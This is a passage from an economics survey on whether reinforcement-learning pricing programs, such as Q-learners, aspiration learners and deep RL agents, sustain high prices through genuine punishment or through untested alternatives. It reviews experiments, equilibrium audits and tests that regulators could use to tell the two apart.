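A small memory can also support cooperation by keeping a player from counting the rounds. When players know how many rounds they will play, cooperation unravels from the last round backwards, but a player that cannot count them does not know when the last round has come and so cannot take advantage of it.

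### Repeating what was good enough

Robert Bush and Frederick Mosteller modelled learning by satisfaction in 1955. In the version that later researchers applied to games, the agent has an aspiration level, which is the payoff it treats as satisfactory, and a probability of taking each action. After each round it calculates a stimulus:

stimulus = (payoff − aspiration) / largest possible gap between a payoff and the aspiration

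It then updates the probability of the action it just took:

- after a positive stimulus, new probability = old probability + l × stimulus × (1 − old probability)
- after a negative stimulus, new probability = old probability + l × stimulus × old probability

Here l is the learning rate. The agent uses only its own action and payoff, so it needs no information about whether a rival exists.

Suppose two sellers in the two-price game each have an aspiration of 0.5, a learning rate of 0.5 and a 50% chance of charging H. If both charge H, each earns 0.7, the stimulus is 0.4, and the chance of H rises to 60%. If both charge L, each earns 0.3 and becomes less likely to repeat L, so the chance of H also rises to 60%. If their prices differ, the seller at H earns well below its aspiration and the seller at L earns well above it, so the chance of H falls to 25% for both.

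### Win-stay, lose-shift

An agent that reacts as strongly as possible always repeats a satisfactory action and always drops an unsatisfactory one. If its aspiration is fixed between 0.3 and 0.7, it follows a rule called win-stay, lose-shift (also known as Pavlov). Two sellers that use this rule both end up charging high prices from any starting point.

| Prices now (A, B) | Profits (A, B) | Next round | Round after that |
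|---|---|---|---|
| H, H | 0.7, 0.7 | H, H | H, H |
| L, L | 0.3, 0.3 | H, H | H, H |
| H, L | 0, 1 | L, L | H, H |
| L, H | 1, 0 | L, L | H, H |

When the prices differ, the seller that earned nothing switches to L, and the one that earned 1 stays at L. Both then earn 0.3, which satisfies neither, so both switch to H. The sellers recover from an accidental price cut in the same way.

This recovery also punishes a deliberate cut. A seller that undercuts gains 0.3 at once and loses 0.4 in the next round, when both charge L. If it undercuts in every round, its rival alternates between H and L, and the undercutter averages 0.65 instead of 0.7. At a discount factor of 0.95, undercutting forever is worth 13.2 and staying at H is worth 14. Staying at H is the best reply for any discount factor above 0.75, so prices would stay high if a patient, fully rational seller replaced one of these two. The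 rule works as a reward-punishment scheme although it contains no plan to punish, and Q-learners that remember one round can learn it too.

This depends on the payoffs. If joint low prices paid more than 0.4, undercutting in every round would average more than 0.7. The rule also does badly against a rival that always charges L, as Masuda and Nakamura (2018) note in *Numerical analysis of a reinforcement learning model with the dynamic aspiration level*. In the two-price game, it would average 0.15 against such a rival, half of what it could earn by always charging L itself.

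Other fixed aspirations do not work as well. In *Evolution of cooperation facilitated by reinforcement learning with adaptive aspiration levels*, Tanabe and Masuda (2018) compared five types of agent that react with full strength and make rare mistakes, with aspirations ranging from below the worst payoff to above the best one. The only pairing that cooperated almost all the time was two win-stay, lose-shift agents. In the two-price game, a seller with an aspiration between 0 and 0.3 would be satisfied with joint low prices, and one with an aspiration above 0.7 would be dissatisfied with joint high prices.

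### A lucky run that locks in

Agents that react less strongly can also end up cooperating, but they need luck. Michael Macy and Andreas Flache called this "stochastic collusion" in *Learning Dynamics in Social Dilemmas* (2002). In one of their main examples, two Bush-Mosteller learners, each with an aspiration of 2, play a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. They tend to drift towards a 37% chance of cooperating, where the expected increases and decreases in that chance balance. By the same calculation, learners in the two-price game with an aspiration of 0.5 reach this balance at a one-third chance of charging H.

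A chance run of matching actions can carry the learners away from this point. Each match makes both more likely to cooperate in the next round. If the run lasts long enough, their chance of defecting shrinks so quickly that they may never defect again. Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Gotts (2008), who replicated the model in *Reinforcement Learning Dynamics in Social Dilemmas*, calculated that two learners with a 90% chance of cooperating and a learning rate of 0.5 have a 44% chance of cooperating in every round from then on.

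The learning rate largely determines how long the learners wait for such a run. At a rate of 0.5, seven matches in a row raise the chance of cooperating from 37% to above 90%. At a rate of 1/16, the same increase takes nearly 60. In 1,000 simulations at the faster rate, almost all the learners were nearly certain to cooperate after 512 rounds. At the slower rate, their chances of cooperating were still clustered around 37% after two million rounds.

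In theory, slow learners also lock in eventually if their aspirations lie between the payoffs for joint defection and joint cooperation. But this can take so long that it doesn't matter in practice. Slowing the learners down is therefore an effective remedy here, as it was for Dou and colleagues' speculators in noisy markets.

Aspirations determine which outcomes can lock in. When Izquierdo and colleagues lowered the aspiration to 0.5, joint defection became satisfactory too. Learners that started with a 90% chance of cooperating locked into cooperation in about 70% of runs and into defection in about 30%.

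Small mistakes prevent permanent lock-in. If learners with an aspiration of 2 take the wrong action once in a thousand rounds, a single defection can end a long run of cooperation. They soon return to cooperating at a learning rate of 0.5, but usually take much longer at 0.25. At the lower aspiration, mistakes favour defection, because one mistaken defection can break up joint cooperation, while one mistaken cooperation makes both learners more likely to defect.

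Flache and Macy (2002) found stochastic collusion in a second learning model, the Roth-Erev model, but identified hidden assumptions that limit how general the result is.

### Aspirations that follow experience

A fixed aspiration doesn't explain why a seller would consider 0.5 satisfactory and not 0.2. Ray, Karandikar and colleagues (1998) let aspirations adjust slowly to players' payoffs, with occasional random shifts. A player switches its action only if its payoff falls short of its aspiration, with a probability that depends on the size of the shortfall. They proved that if aspirations adjust slowly enough and random shifts are rare enough, both players eventually cooperate most of the time.

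Tanabe and Masuda describe how a single mistake can start this process in a closely related model. Suppose two sellers react with full strength and both charge L. Each is used to earning 0.3, so that is its aspiration. After every round, each seller's aspiration moves a tenth of the way towards its latest profit. Seller A then charges H by mistake.

| Round | A charges | B charges | A's aspiration afterwards | B's aspiration afterwards |
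|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | H (mistake) | L | 0.270 | 0.370 |
| 2 | L | L | 0.273 | 0.363 |
| 3 | L | H | 0.346 | 0.327 |
| 4 | L | L | 0.341 | 0.324 |
| 5 | H | H | 0.377 | 0.362 |

The mistake gives seller B a profit of 1, which raises its aspiration above 0.3. Seller B tries H in round 3, which gives seller A a profit of 1 and raises A's aspiration too. In round 4, a profit of 0.3 is below both sellers' aspirations, so they switch to H. Their aspirations then climb towards 0.7.

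A price cut does not reverse this. It leads to one round of joint low prices, and the profit of 0.3 is now so far below both sellers' aspirations that they return to H. In the two-price game, one mistake is enough to end the low prices if the sellers' aspirations move less than about 35% of the way to the latest profit each round. Without mistakes, they would stay at L. Random actions therefore help these sellers coordinate, although they disrupt learners with fixed aspirations.

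In Masuda and Nakamura's simulations, learners cooperated in most rounds, often within the first 100, if they reacted strongly to their payoffs and adjusted their aspirations slowly. This remained broadly true when they took the wrong action 10% of the time. They cooperated much less often when their aspirations moved but they reacted as weakly as Macy and Flache's learners.

Related results suggest that cooperation does not depend on one particular formula. Cho and Williams cite a proof by In-Koo Cho and Akihiko Matsui (2005) that, under a general condition, joint cooperation is the only stable outcome when players in a prisoner's dilemma learn by aspiration.

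Dixon (2000) applied the idea to firms whose investors expect at least the average profit in the economy. A firm that earns less has to try something else. Firms that compete hard therefore keep changing their behaviour, while firms that share high profits have no reason to. As more markets settle at high profits, the average rises, and firms in the remaining markets have to earn more to meet it. Dixon concluded that, under fairly general assumptions, this pushes the firms in every market towards collusion in the long run. Firms don't need to see their rivals' prices for this to happen, but investors' expectations link each market to all the others.

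### Too little memory to count to the end

Suppose two sellers know that they will play the two-price game exactly ten times. In round 10 there are no later rounds to affect, so both charge L. Each can predict this, so neither has a reason to charge H in round 9, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Two fully rational sellers therefore earn 3 each in total, although each would earn 7 if both always charged H.

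Abraham Neyman showed in *Bounded Complexity Justifies Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (1985) that a limit on memory can block this argument. He modelled players as finite automata, machines with a fixed number of internal states. Each state specifies an action, and the next state depends on the current state and the other player's last action. As Aaronson (2011) explains in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, cooperation becomes an equilibrium if both machines have at least two states but fewer states than there are rounds.

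The two-price game shows why both bounds matter. A machine needs two states to charge H until its rival charges L and then charge L for the rest of the game. Against this machine, the most profitable plan is to charge H for nine rounds and L in the tenth, which earns 7.3. But a machine following this plan receives the same input every round while both charge H. If it returned to an earlier state, it would repeat the same loop and charge H forever. It therefore needs ten different states to switch to L in round 10.

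A machine with nine states can undercut in round 9 at the latest. It then earns 8 × 0.7 + 1 + 0.3 = 6.9, which is less than the 7 it would earn by never undercutting, and undercutting earlier earns less still. With two to nine states, therefore, neither seller can gain by deviating. A tenth state makes last-round undercutting possible, and this equilibrium disappears.

Without the players' limits, this form of coordination disappears. In *Game Theory with Costly Computation*, Halpern and Pass (2008) note that researchers have also constructed cooperative equilibria that need large automata. In these equilibria, players act randomly for a while and have to remember what they did, which requires many states. Halpern and Pass doubt that such complicated strategies explain why people cooperate in experiments.

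For pricing, the assumption of a known last round is a more important restriction. It might fit a fixed series of auctions, but most shops do not know when they will stop competing. Without a known last round, patient sellers with plenty of memory can keep prices high by threatening retaliation, so they do not need a limit on their ability to count rounds.

### Memory at a price

A player may be able to use more memory but decide that the benefit is too small to justify it. Halpern and Pass study this choice using tit-for-tat, the strategy of cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. Their players see that last move at the start of each round, so they need memory of their own to keep track of the round number but not to play tit-for-tat.

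In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and −3 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets −5. The best reply to tit-for-tat is to cooperate until the last round and then defect, which gains an extra 2. With N rounds and a discount factor of δ, this gain is worth 2 × δ^N at the start. If using memory lowers a player's payoff by at least that much, both players using tit-for-tat is an equilibrium, as long as δ is above 0.5 and there are more than two rounds.

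Even a tiny charge for memory can sustain cooperation in a long game. With 100 rounds and δ = 0.95, a charge of 0.012 is enough, while cooperating throughout is worth about 57. With ten rounds, the charge has to be 1.2, while cooperating throughout is worth 23.

Removing the penalty on memory for only one player changes little. That player defects in the last round, but the other still uses tit-for-tat, so both cooperate in every round before it. Removing the coordination in this model would require making the penalty small for both players.

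### When the cost of memory destroys cooperation

Ariel Rubinstein reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1986) for a game with no end. His players choose the machine with the highest average payoff and break ties by choosing the one with the fewest states. This small preference for simplicity is enough to undermine the machine that punishes defection forever. While both players cooperate, neither uses its punishment state, so each would prefer a one-state machine that always cooperates, but the other player could then defect without being punished.

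Halpern and Pass penalize players for counting rounds but not for responding to the last move, so the penalty removes a way to cheat. Rubinstein instead penalizes them for every state, including the one that stores the threat.

Muhammad and Joseph (2026), in *Equilibrium Thresholds in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with State Costs*, calculate how high the state cost can be before cooperation becomes impossible. Each player uses a machine to play the game and earns its long-run average payoff minus a cost for each of the machine's states. Both machines begin with a "password" of N rounds of defection and then cooperate. Any departure sends the machine back to the start of the password, so the same states also serve as the punishment. A player cannot delete these states to lower its cost, because a smaller machine cannot produce the password and then cooperate.

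In the two-price game, this works as long as the cost per state is at most

(0.4 × N − 0.3) / (N × (N + 1))

Here 0.4 is the gain from joint high prices over joint low ones, and 0.3 is the gain from undercutting. The formula gives 0.05 for a one-round password, 0.083 for two rounds and 0.075 for three, so two rounds are best. Both sellers then charge L twice and H from then on, using three states each. A seller that always charged L would need only one state. It would keep resetting its rival's machine and would average (0.3 + 0.3 + 1) / 3 = 0.53 before costs. At a cost of 0.05 per state, a seller using the password machine earns 0.55 after costs, and one that always charges L earns 0.48. At a cost of 0.1, they earn 0.40 and 0.43, so always charging L is more profitable.

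Above a cost of 0.083, no equilibrium in the two-price game sustains joint high prices, but the sellers can still take turns undercutting each other in equilibrium up to a cost of 0.15. Each uses two states and earns 1 in one round and nothing in the next, an average of 0.5. Taking turns harms buyers less than joint high prices do, since one seller is always charging L. Above 0.4, the only equilibrium is for both sellers to charge L. Muhammad and Joseph conjecture that in games like this one, only joint defection remains an equilibrium above the higher of the password and turn-taking limits, which here would be 0.15.

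The password also works only if the sellers cannot replace their machines after choosing them. Once both are charging H, the password's states are useless, so a seller that could replace its machine would drop them. Muhammad and Joseph prove that if players can replace their machines at any time, any positive cost rules out lasting joint cooperation. Turn-taking can still last under this condition because both sellers keep using both of their states.

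Other ways of counting complexity give different results. Jeffrey Banks and Rangarajan Sundaram (1990) also counted the transitions between states, and found that players defect in every round. Hernández and Solan (2018), in *Bounded Computational Capacity Equilibrium*, instead let players choose their machines at random, so that neither knows which machine the other is using. As the penalty for memory approaches zero, all average payoffs above what each player can secure for itself become possible again, including those from joint cooperation.

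### Equilibria that learners may not find

The results on memory identify pairs of machines that neither player would want to deviate from. Hernández and Solan state that their concept does not cover how the players arrived at their machines. Two learners that start without knowledge would have to develop matching passwords while both were still changing their behaviour, and always charging L would remain an equilibrium throughout. The results on aspirations are better evidence about learners because they describe how behaviour changes from round to round, although the change can take a very long time.

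Evolutionary models show which machines would survive if successful ones spread and new ones occasionally appeared. Muhammad and Joseph report that Ken Binmore and Larry Samuelson (1992) found that when complexity only breaks ties, as in Rubinstein's model, the surviving outcomes maximize the players' joint payoff. David Cooper (1996) instead subtracted a penalty for each state. If that penalty was small enough, stable strategies could yield close to any payoff between joint defection and joint cooperation. How a model penalizes memory therefore affects whether evolution would select high prices or merely allow them.

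## Do learned high prices rest on punishment or on untested alternatives?

If a rule as simple as win-stay, lose-shift can punish price cuts, programs might learn to punish by trial and error. Calvano and colleagues concluded from their 2020 experiment that Q-learners do this. Later researchers repeated the experiment and found the same high prices, but several doubt that punishment explains them. They suspect prices stay high because the programs have stopped trying alternatives that would earn them more.

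### The 2020 experiment

Two Q-learners competed in the standard two-seller market, choosing among 15 prices from 1.43 to 1.97, a range that starts just below the competitive price and ends just above the monopoly price. Each seller remembered only one round, so it had 225 situations to learn about. The discount factor was 0.95. The sellers began by choosing at random, and their rate of random choices then fell towards zero. In the main version, each seller tried each price about 20 times in each situation through random choices alone. A run ended when neither seller's strategy had changed for 100,000 rounds, which usually took between 400,000 and several million rounds.

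Calvano and colleagues tried 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration, with 1,000 runs of each. The average profit-based collusion index was between 0.70 and 0.90. In the main version, both sellers settled on the same constant price in 28% of runs and on different constant prices in 37%. In the remaining runs their prices cycled, mostly with a period of two rounds.

To find out why neither seller undercut the other, the researchers held the learned strategies fixed and forced one seller to cut its price for one round, to the level that would earn it the most in that round. In the next round the rival lowered its price too, and both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven rounds. When both sellers had been charging 1.78, for example, the rival dropped to about 1.54. The forced cut reduced the deviating seller's discounted profit by 3% to 4% on average and was unprofitable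 in more than 95% of cases.

### The case for real collusion

Other results also pointed to punishment. Sellers without memory earned little more than the competitive profit. When the researchers lowered the discount factor to 0.35, which makes future retaliation matter much less, the index fell from above 0.80 to 0.16. Across the 10,000 combinations, harsher price cuts by the rival correlated with higher profits, at 0.76.

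Calvano and colleagues also checked whether the sellers could have earned more. In about half of the runs of the main version, each seller's strategy was a best reply to the other's in the situations they reached. Over all runs, sellers lost an average of only 0.2% by not playing a best reply. Equilibria were more common when the sellers had explored more.

Prices stayed high under most changes to the market. The index was 0.64 with three sellers and 0.56 with four, and it stayed at 0.70 or above when demand varied at random. It fell below 0.60 when one seller kept entering and leaving. In that version, retaliation was mild, price cuts were often profitable, and fewer than 10% of runs ended in an equilibrium. So even in the original experiment, some high prices lasted without an effective threat of retaliation.

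In a 2023 note, Calvano and colleagues proposed three criteria for telling genuine collusion from spurious collusion. Genuine collusion should disappear when sellers have no memory, it should disappear when they care only about the present, and a forced price cut should bring retaliation. In their tests, learners that explored at random met all three criteria, but learners that started with inflated estimates kept their prices high even with a discount factor close to zero.

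Lowering the discount factor is a less clean test of punishment than it looks. As the 2020 paper acknowledges, it also makes new profits count more relative to old estimates. By the paper's approximation, going from 0.95 to 0.35 makes learning 13 times as fast. Some of the fall in prices could therefore come from a change in how the sellers learn rather than from a weaker threat of punishment.

### Checking every strategy with two prices

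With 15 prices there are far too many possible strategies to list. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, allowed only the competitive price (L) and the monopoly price (H). A strategy then specifies a price for each of four situations, which gives 16 strategies and 256 pairs, so they could check every pair.

Only three pairs of strategies can be equilibria: both sellers always charge L; both use win-stay, lose-shift; or both use grim trigger, which charges H until somebody charges L and then charges L forever. The last two involve punishment.

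In 1,000 simulations, 41% of pairs settled on win-stay, lose-shift, 2.4% on grim trigger and 3.6% on always charging L. The other 53% settled on strategies that were not in equilibrium. Both sellers charged H about 75% of the time. By these figures, at least two-fifths of the joint high pricing came from pairs in which at least one seller could have gained by switching strategy.

Den Boer and colleagues also show that a price can drop and recover after a forced cut even when the strategies are not an equilibrium. Suppose both sellers charge L after any round in which seller A undercut seller B, and H after every other round. If a researcher forces A to cut its price, both charge L in the next round and then return to H. With the payoffs of the two-price game and a discount factor of 0.95, A gains 0.3 from the cut and then loses 0.38, which looks like a successful punishment. But B is not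 punished for undercutting A, so B could charge L in every round and earn 1 each time. A researcher would notice this by also forcing B to cut its price, but not by forcing only A.

The same simulations contain good evidence that some learners respond to real incentives. Cooperating with a rival is not worthwhile while the rival still picks many of its prices at random. Den Boer and colleagues calculated that grim trigger becomes an equilibrium only when the exploration rate falls below about 52%, and win-stay, lose-shift only when it falls below about 29%. The rate reached these levels after 6,633 and 12,308 rounds. Pairs began to settle on each strategy only after it had become an equilibrium.

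More exploration also produced more of this coordination. When exploration faded fastest, 1% of pairs reached one of the two punishing equilibria. The share rose to 16% when exploration faded a tenth as fast, 46% when it faded a hundredth as fast, and about 55% at even slower rates. So for sellers that remember the last round, removing a limit on exploration can lead to strategic coordination instead of competition.

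In the version of *Artificial Collusion* that *Management Science* published in 2026, den Boer and colleagues conclude that Q-learning can reach collusive equilibria, but too slowly to be useful to a firm. At a discount factor of 0.95, everything a seller earns after the first 165 rounds adds less than 0.1% to its discounted profit, and during those rounds the sellers are still choosing prices almost entirely at random. The researchers add that collusion also requires competitors to start the same program at the same moment with the same settings. These are reasons to doubt that firms would choose such programs, but they do not explain what keeps prices high once the programs have learned.

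### Price rises bring price wars too

A seller that raises its price gives its rival extra customers, so a cartel would have little reason to punish it. Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, found that Q-learners still responded to price rises with price wars. Some learners settled on outcomes that were worse for them than the competitive outcome, and also punished departures from these.

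Calvano and colleagues replied in their 2023 note that programs that punish price rises as well as price cuts are still genuinely colluding, since grim trigger does the same. They are correct on this point, because a threat to punish every price change includes a threat to punish cuts. But they call the behaviour puzzling for programs that learn by trial and error.

The learned tables suggest a simpler explanation. Calvano and colleagues report that, averaged over many runs, the tables set fairly competitive prices in most situations other than the one where the sellers settled, so almost any price change, up or down, leads to lower prices. This would also explain why the size of a forced cut hardly affected the rival's response. When both sellers had been charging 1.78, the rival lowered its price by about 13% whether the cut was large or small.

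After small price cuts, both sellers' prices fell by more than the cut. Calvano and colleagues take this as a sign of punishment, because prices that were merely drifting back to their resting point should not first move further from it. That argument is weaker if the sellers' tables lead them to set low prices in most other situations, since even a small cut would then cause a large drop.

In *Less than meets the eye* (2024), Lambin argues that the high prices and the apparent punishment both come from sellers experimenting at the same time and from estimates that change slowly, and that neither causes the other. Lambin adds that such outcomes can appear quickly even among learners without memory. Spontaneous coupling is an example. But Lambin's account cannot fully explain the response to the forced price cuts of 2020, because the sellers' estimates were not changing during that test, so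 the low prices must already have been in their tables.

### What happens with a new partner

A program that has learned a general rule for punishing price cuts should be able to use it against a new rival. In *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022) trained pairs of Q-learners in the same market with 20 prices, then switched off learning and matched sellers from different runs. Even when the runs differed only in their random draws, coordination broke down and the sellers played roughly as in the one-round Nash equilibrium. More rounds did not restore high prices unless the sellers could learn again, and then it took a long time.

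Calvano and colleagues had already re-matched sellers in 2020, but they let the sellers keep learning. The profit index dropped from 0.85 to about 0.20, then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original training time.

These results show that the coordination depends on the particular pair of programs, but it could still have rested on a real threat of punishment. Muhammad and Joseph's password machines would fail in the same way if one required two opening rounds of low prices and the other required three. Each would classify the other's opening as a deviation and restart, even though both came from pairs in equilibrium.

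Eschenbaum and colleagues found that, for some settings, coordination could survive re-matching with new rivals if each seller remembered only its own last price. This restriction forced sellers to learn simpler patterns that depended less on a particular rival. Once learning stops, these sellers cannot retaliate, because a rival's actions do not affect their next price. The coordination that carried over best to new rivals therefore could not have depended on threats of retaliation.

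*Algorithmic Collusion Detection* reports that learners can develop "self-punishment schemes" that keep prices high. A regulator who checks only whether a program uses its rivals' past prices could therefore miss these schemes.

### An audit of 1,024 pairs

In 2026, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso applied these tests together to one set of programs. They trained 1,024 pairs in the 15-price market for two million rounds each, then switched off learning and exploration.

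After one seller was forced to cut its price for one round, the rival lowered its price in 1,013 pairs, and prices returned to their earlier pattern in 98% of pairs. The cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs. On average, the deviating seller gained 0.035 in the round of the cut and lost 0.208 afterwards.

The researchers then asked whether a seller could have earned more with a different plan. A frozen rival's next price depends only on the last two prices, so they could calculate the best reply to that rival exactly. This reply would have raised a seller's discounted profit by 17.5% on average. Only 124 of the 2,048 sellers were playing a best reply, and both sellers were doing so in only one pair.

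A seller can profit from a planned series of prices even though a single cut is unprofitable. After a forced cut, the deviating seller returns to its learned table, which usually has it charge low prices for several rounds, as its rival does. A seller that knew its rival's table could instead charge whatever price led the rival to return to a high price soonest, and then undercut it again.

This is the strongest evidence against the original interpretation, because coordination is strategic only if neither seller can gain by deviating. The retaliation made one kind of price cut unprofitable, but the sellers kept their prices high because they never tried the more profitable plans. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso suggest that the outcome is a self-confirming equilibrium.

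They also ran several other tests.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Force one seller up to the monopoly price | The rival cut its price in 960 of 1,024 pairs, to about 1.51 on average |
| Match a seller with a grim-trigger rival that starts at a high price | 77% of sellers undercut the rival within four rounds and never cooperated again |
| Start a pair from each of the 225 situations | 89% of pairs always ended in the same price pattern |
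| Replace the learned tables with random ones | Prices returned after 70% of forced cuts, in 14 rounds on average, compared with 99% and 5 rounds for trained pairs |
| Re-match sellers from different runs | The collusion index, measured by price, fell from 0.67 to 0.13 |

The random tables are a useful comparison because they cannot contain a learned threat. With only 225 situations, play between any two fixed tables must eventually repeat, and it often returns to where it was before. A return alone is therefore not evidence of punishment, although training made the return faster and more reliable.

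The researchers also wrote two punishment rules by hand in a table of the same size. Under one, a seller charged the competitive price until its rival stopped undercutting and then forgave it, while under the other, the seller never forgave. Both rules worked as intended, so the sellers' memory was large enough for a real punishment rule. The way they learned kept them from finding one.

Some of these tests are weaker evidence about deterrence than others. Calvano and colleagues had already found that 92% of their pairs returned to the same prices from every situation, and took this as evidence that the sellers could restart cooperation. Sellers can return to the same prices and still pose a real threat, as patient win-stay, lose-shift sellers do. The tests with grim trigger and with new partners show how sellers treat strangers, but an equilibrium only requires each seller to reply best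 to its actual rival. Calculating the best reply avoids both problems.

### Reconciling the equilibrium checks

Calvano and colleagues found an equilibrium in about half of their runs, whereas Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found one in a single pair out of 1,024. The later researchers think the 2020 check tested whether a seller could gain by changing one price and then returning to its learned strategy. Their own check tested whether a seller could gain by deviating for as long as that was profitable. If they are right about the 2020 check, both results can be true.

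Training also differed. The audited sellers learned for a fixed number of rounds and restarted from random prices every 10,000 rounds, while the original sellers trained without restarts until their strategies were stable. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso therefore trained five more pairs the original way. The forced one-round cut was unprofitable in all five, and the best reply would have raised profit by 10.4%. Better training seems to reduce the missed gain but not eliminate it, although five pairs are too few to estimate how often well-trained sellers reach an equilibrium.

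The audit also found that the price index dropped from 0.64 to 0.23 when sellers could choose from 200 prices instead of 15, but this drop probably reflects short training. The researchers argue that a finer grid weakens coordination by spreading the same exploration over more situations. But a seller with 200 prices has eight million table entries, and two million rounds are too few to update most of them. The starting estimates in the 2020 experiment are calculated for a rival that chooses prices at random. The best price against such a rival is about 1.58, which also gives a price index of 0.23, so these sellers had probably learned very little. Calvano and colleagues, who continued training until strategies were stable, still found a profit index of 0.70 with 100 prices.

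All of this concerns table-based learners in one simulated market with one discount factor. The re-matching and price-rise tests would also work on neural networks, but the argument that prices must eventually repeat depends on there being a small, fixed number of situations.

### Learners that do reach a punishing strategy

In simpler games, Q-learners can learn effective punishment. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand et al., 2023) proves that two Q-learners can move from always defecting to win-stay, lose-shift, and gives explicit conditions for this both without exploration and with ε-greedy exploration.

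The proof relies on self-play, in which a learner faces a copy of itself. The copies have the same estimates, so they switch from L to H in the same round. Bertrand and colleagues point to simulations in which learners that are not copies still cooperate most of the time. Those learners move between several strategies but mostly play win-stay, lose-shift.

*Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025) also reports that Q-learners in a simple market learned to punish price changes, and that the most successful ones used win-stay, lose-shift.

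In these cases, the learners need a limitation to reach high prices but not to keep them. Two copies of the same learner reach the high price, H, because they can only move together. Once both play win-stay, lose-shift in the two-price game, a patient seller would lose by deviating.

The 15-price sellers may have done worse because their table was larger. With two prices and a memory of one round, a table has eight entries, and a learner can test each one many times. With 15 prices, it has 3,375 entries, and the sellers visit most of them only while their rival is still changing its behaviour. They can learn that a simple price cut is followed by losses without learning which sequence of prices would beat their rival.

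### Tests for telling the two apart

None of these tests is enough alone. Forcing a price cut is an easy way to check for retaliation, and calculating the best reply shows whether that retaliation would deter a capable seller.

| Test | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the memory of past prices and retrain | Whether coordination needs that memory | Whether sellers used the memory to punish |
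| Lower the weight on future profit and retrain | Whether coordination depends on future losses, as a threat does | Whether prices fell because the threat weakened or because learning changed |
| Force a one-round price cut on each seller in turn | Whether the rival retaliates and whether that cut pays | Whether a longer plan would pay |
| Force a price rise | Whether the rival reacts only to being undercut | Whether a threat exists, since a real threat may punish any change |
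| Re-match frozen sellers | Whether coordination depends on one particular partner | Whether the original pair was in equilibrium |
| Compare with random tables | How often prices would recover by chance | Why trained sellers recover faster |
| Write a punishment rule by hand | Whether the program has room for one | Whether the program learned one |
| Calculate the best reply to the frozen rival | Whether a seller is missing a gain, and how large it is | Where prices would settle if both sellers could find such gains, or whether an equilibrium without gains relies on threats |

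## What happens when the learners become stronger

The audited Q-learners missed price cuts that would have earned them more. If both sellers could find such cuts, prices might fall to the competitive level, or the sellers might learn threats that make the cuts unprofitable. The outcome depends partly on how the sellers become stronger. They can explore more, use a neural network, care more about future profit or follow a rule with a proven guarantee, and these changes do not all move prices in the same direction.

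Learning faster than a rival can help a seller in one market and hurt it in another. In *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Deng, Schiffer and Bichler (2025) gave two Q-learners different learning rates in the standard two-seller market. The faster learner charged less and earned more, especially when the rates were far apart, such as 0.5 and 0.01. In Dou and colleagues' noisy market, the slower learner did better. Noise probably explains the difference, because a fast learner overreacts to luck, and the standard market has no random demand.

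### More exploration

*Collusion by mistake* (Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov, 2024) analyses two Q-learners without memory in a prisoner's dilemma. If the learners explore at a constant rate forever, they do not settle on cooperation. But if both come to rate cooperation above competition and exploration then fades too quickly, they stop testing competition, and further rounds of cooperation reinforce the mistaken rating.

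Abada and colleagues then simulated two sellers that choose how much to produce and remember only the previous period. Cooperating here means producing less, which raises the price. They compared Q-learners whose exploration rate ended at 0.1%, 1% or 10%, and found that those that explored more cooperated less.

By contrast, Den Boer and colleagues' sellers reached punishing equilibria more often when exploration faded more slowly. The kind of exploration may explain the difference. These sellers explored for longer, but their exploration still faded, and a threat can work once the rival has become predictable. The most exploratory sellers in the 2024 study were still acting at random in a tenth of rounds when training ended, which makes coordination harder to maintain. For sellers with memory, both the amount of exploration and whether it ever stops seem to matter.

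### Replacing the table with a neural network

Tabular Q-learning corrects one entry at a time and has no notion that a price of 1.50 is close to 1.54. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network, so one observation also changes the estimates for similar prices. Three methods recur in the pricing studies:

- A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates the value of each action, as Q-learning does, and trains on a random sample of stored past rounds.
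- Proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the probabilities of different prices directly, in small steps, using recent rounds.
- Soft actor-critic trains one network to choose prices and another to value them, and rewards the first for keeping some randomness.

Deng and colleagues trained pairs of identical learners in the standard market with 15 prices. The collusion index, measured by profit, was about 0.6 for tabular Q-learning, 0.1 for DQN and close to 0 for PPO. The Q-learners trained for a million rounds, and the DQN and PPO learners trained for 100,000.

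Even the DQN figure may not reflect any coordination. On this grid, the one-round game has a Nash equilibrium in which both sellers charge 1.505. Each earns 0.2363 there and would earn 0.2362 by dropping alone to the next price. The profit index when both charge 1.505 is 0.12, so DQN sellers could have scored about 0.1 while competing as hard as the grid allowed.

The researchers also switched off learning in trained Q-learners and matched them against new deep learners. The Q-learners went on charging about 1.8 against DQN and 1.75 against PPO, while the deep learners settled at about 1.6, which is very close to the most profitable one-round reply to 1.8. By the market's formulas, a seller charging 1.6 against a rival at 1.8 earns 0.363, compared with 0.327 if it also charges 1.8. The Q-learner's profit falls to 0.218, slightly below the competitive level.

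A learner starting from nothing found a lasting way to undercut Q-learners, which supports the case that their retaliation does not deter a capable rival. But the two prices still averaged about 1.7, halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices. Buyers gain more when both sellers improve than when only one does.

### Why the deep-learning studies disagree

The same team's earlier study, *Algorithmic Collusion in Dynamic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Schiffer and Bichler, 2024), looks much less reassuring. The team ran each method 50 times in three markets. In the standard market, they classified 76% of runs as competitive for PPO with continuous prices, 40% for PPO with 15 prices, 38% for DQN, 12% for soft actor-critic and none for tabular Q-learning.

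These counts depend heavily on the cut-off. The researchers counted a run as collusive if the two sellers' prices were close together and the price index was above 0.05. Two sellers who both charge 1.505 are in a competitive equilibrium on the grid, but their price index is 0.07, so they would count as collusive. The average price index is more informative. It was 0.004 for PPO with continuous prices and nearly 0 for DQN, while soft actor-critic fell between DQN and tabular Q-learning.

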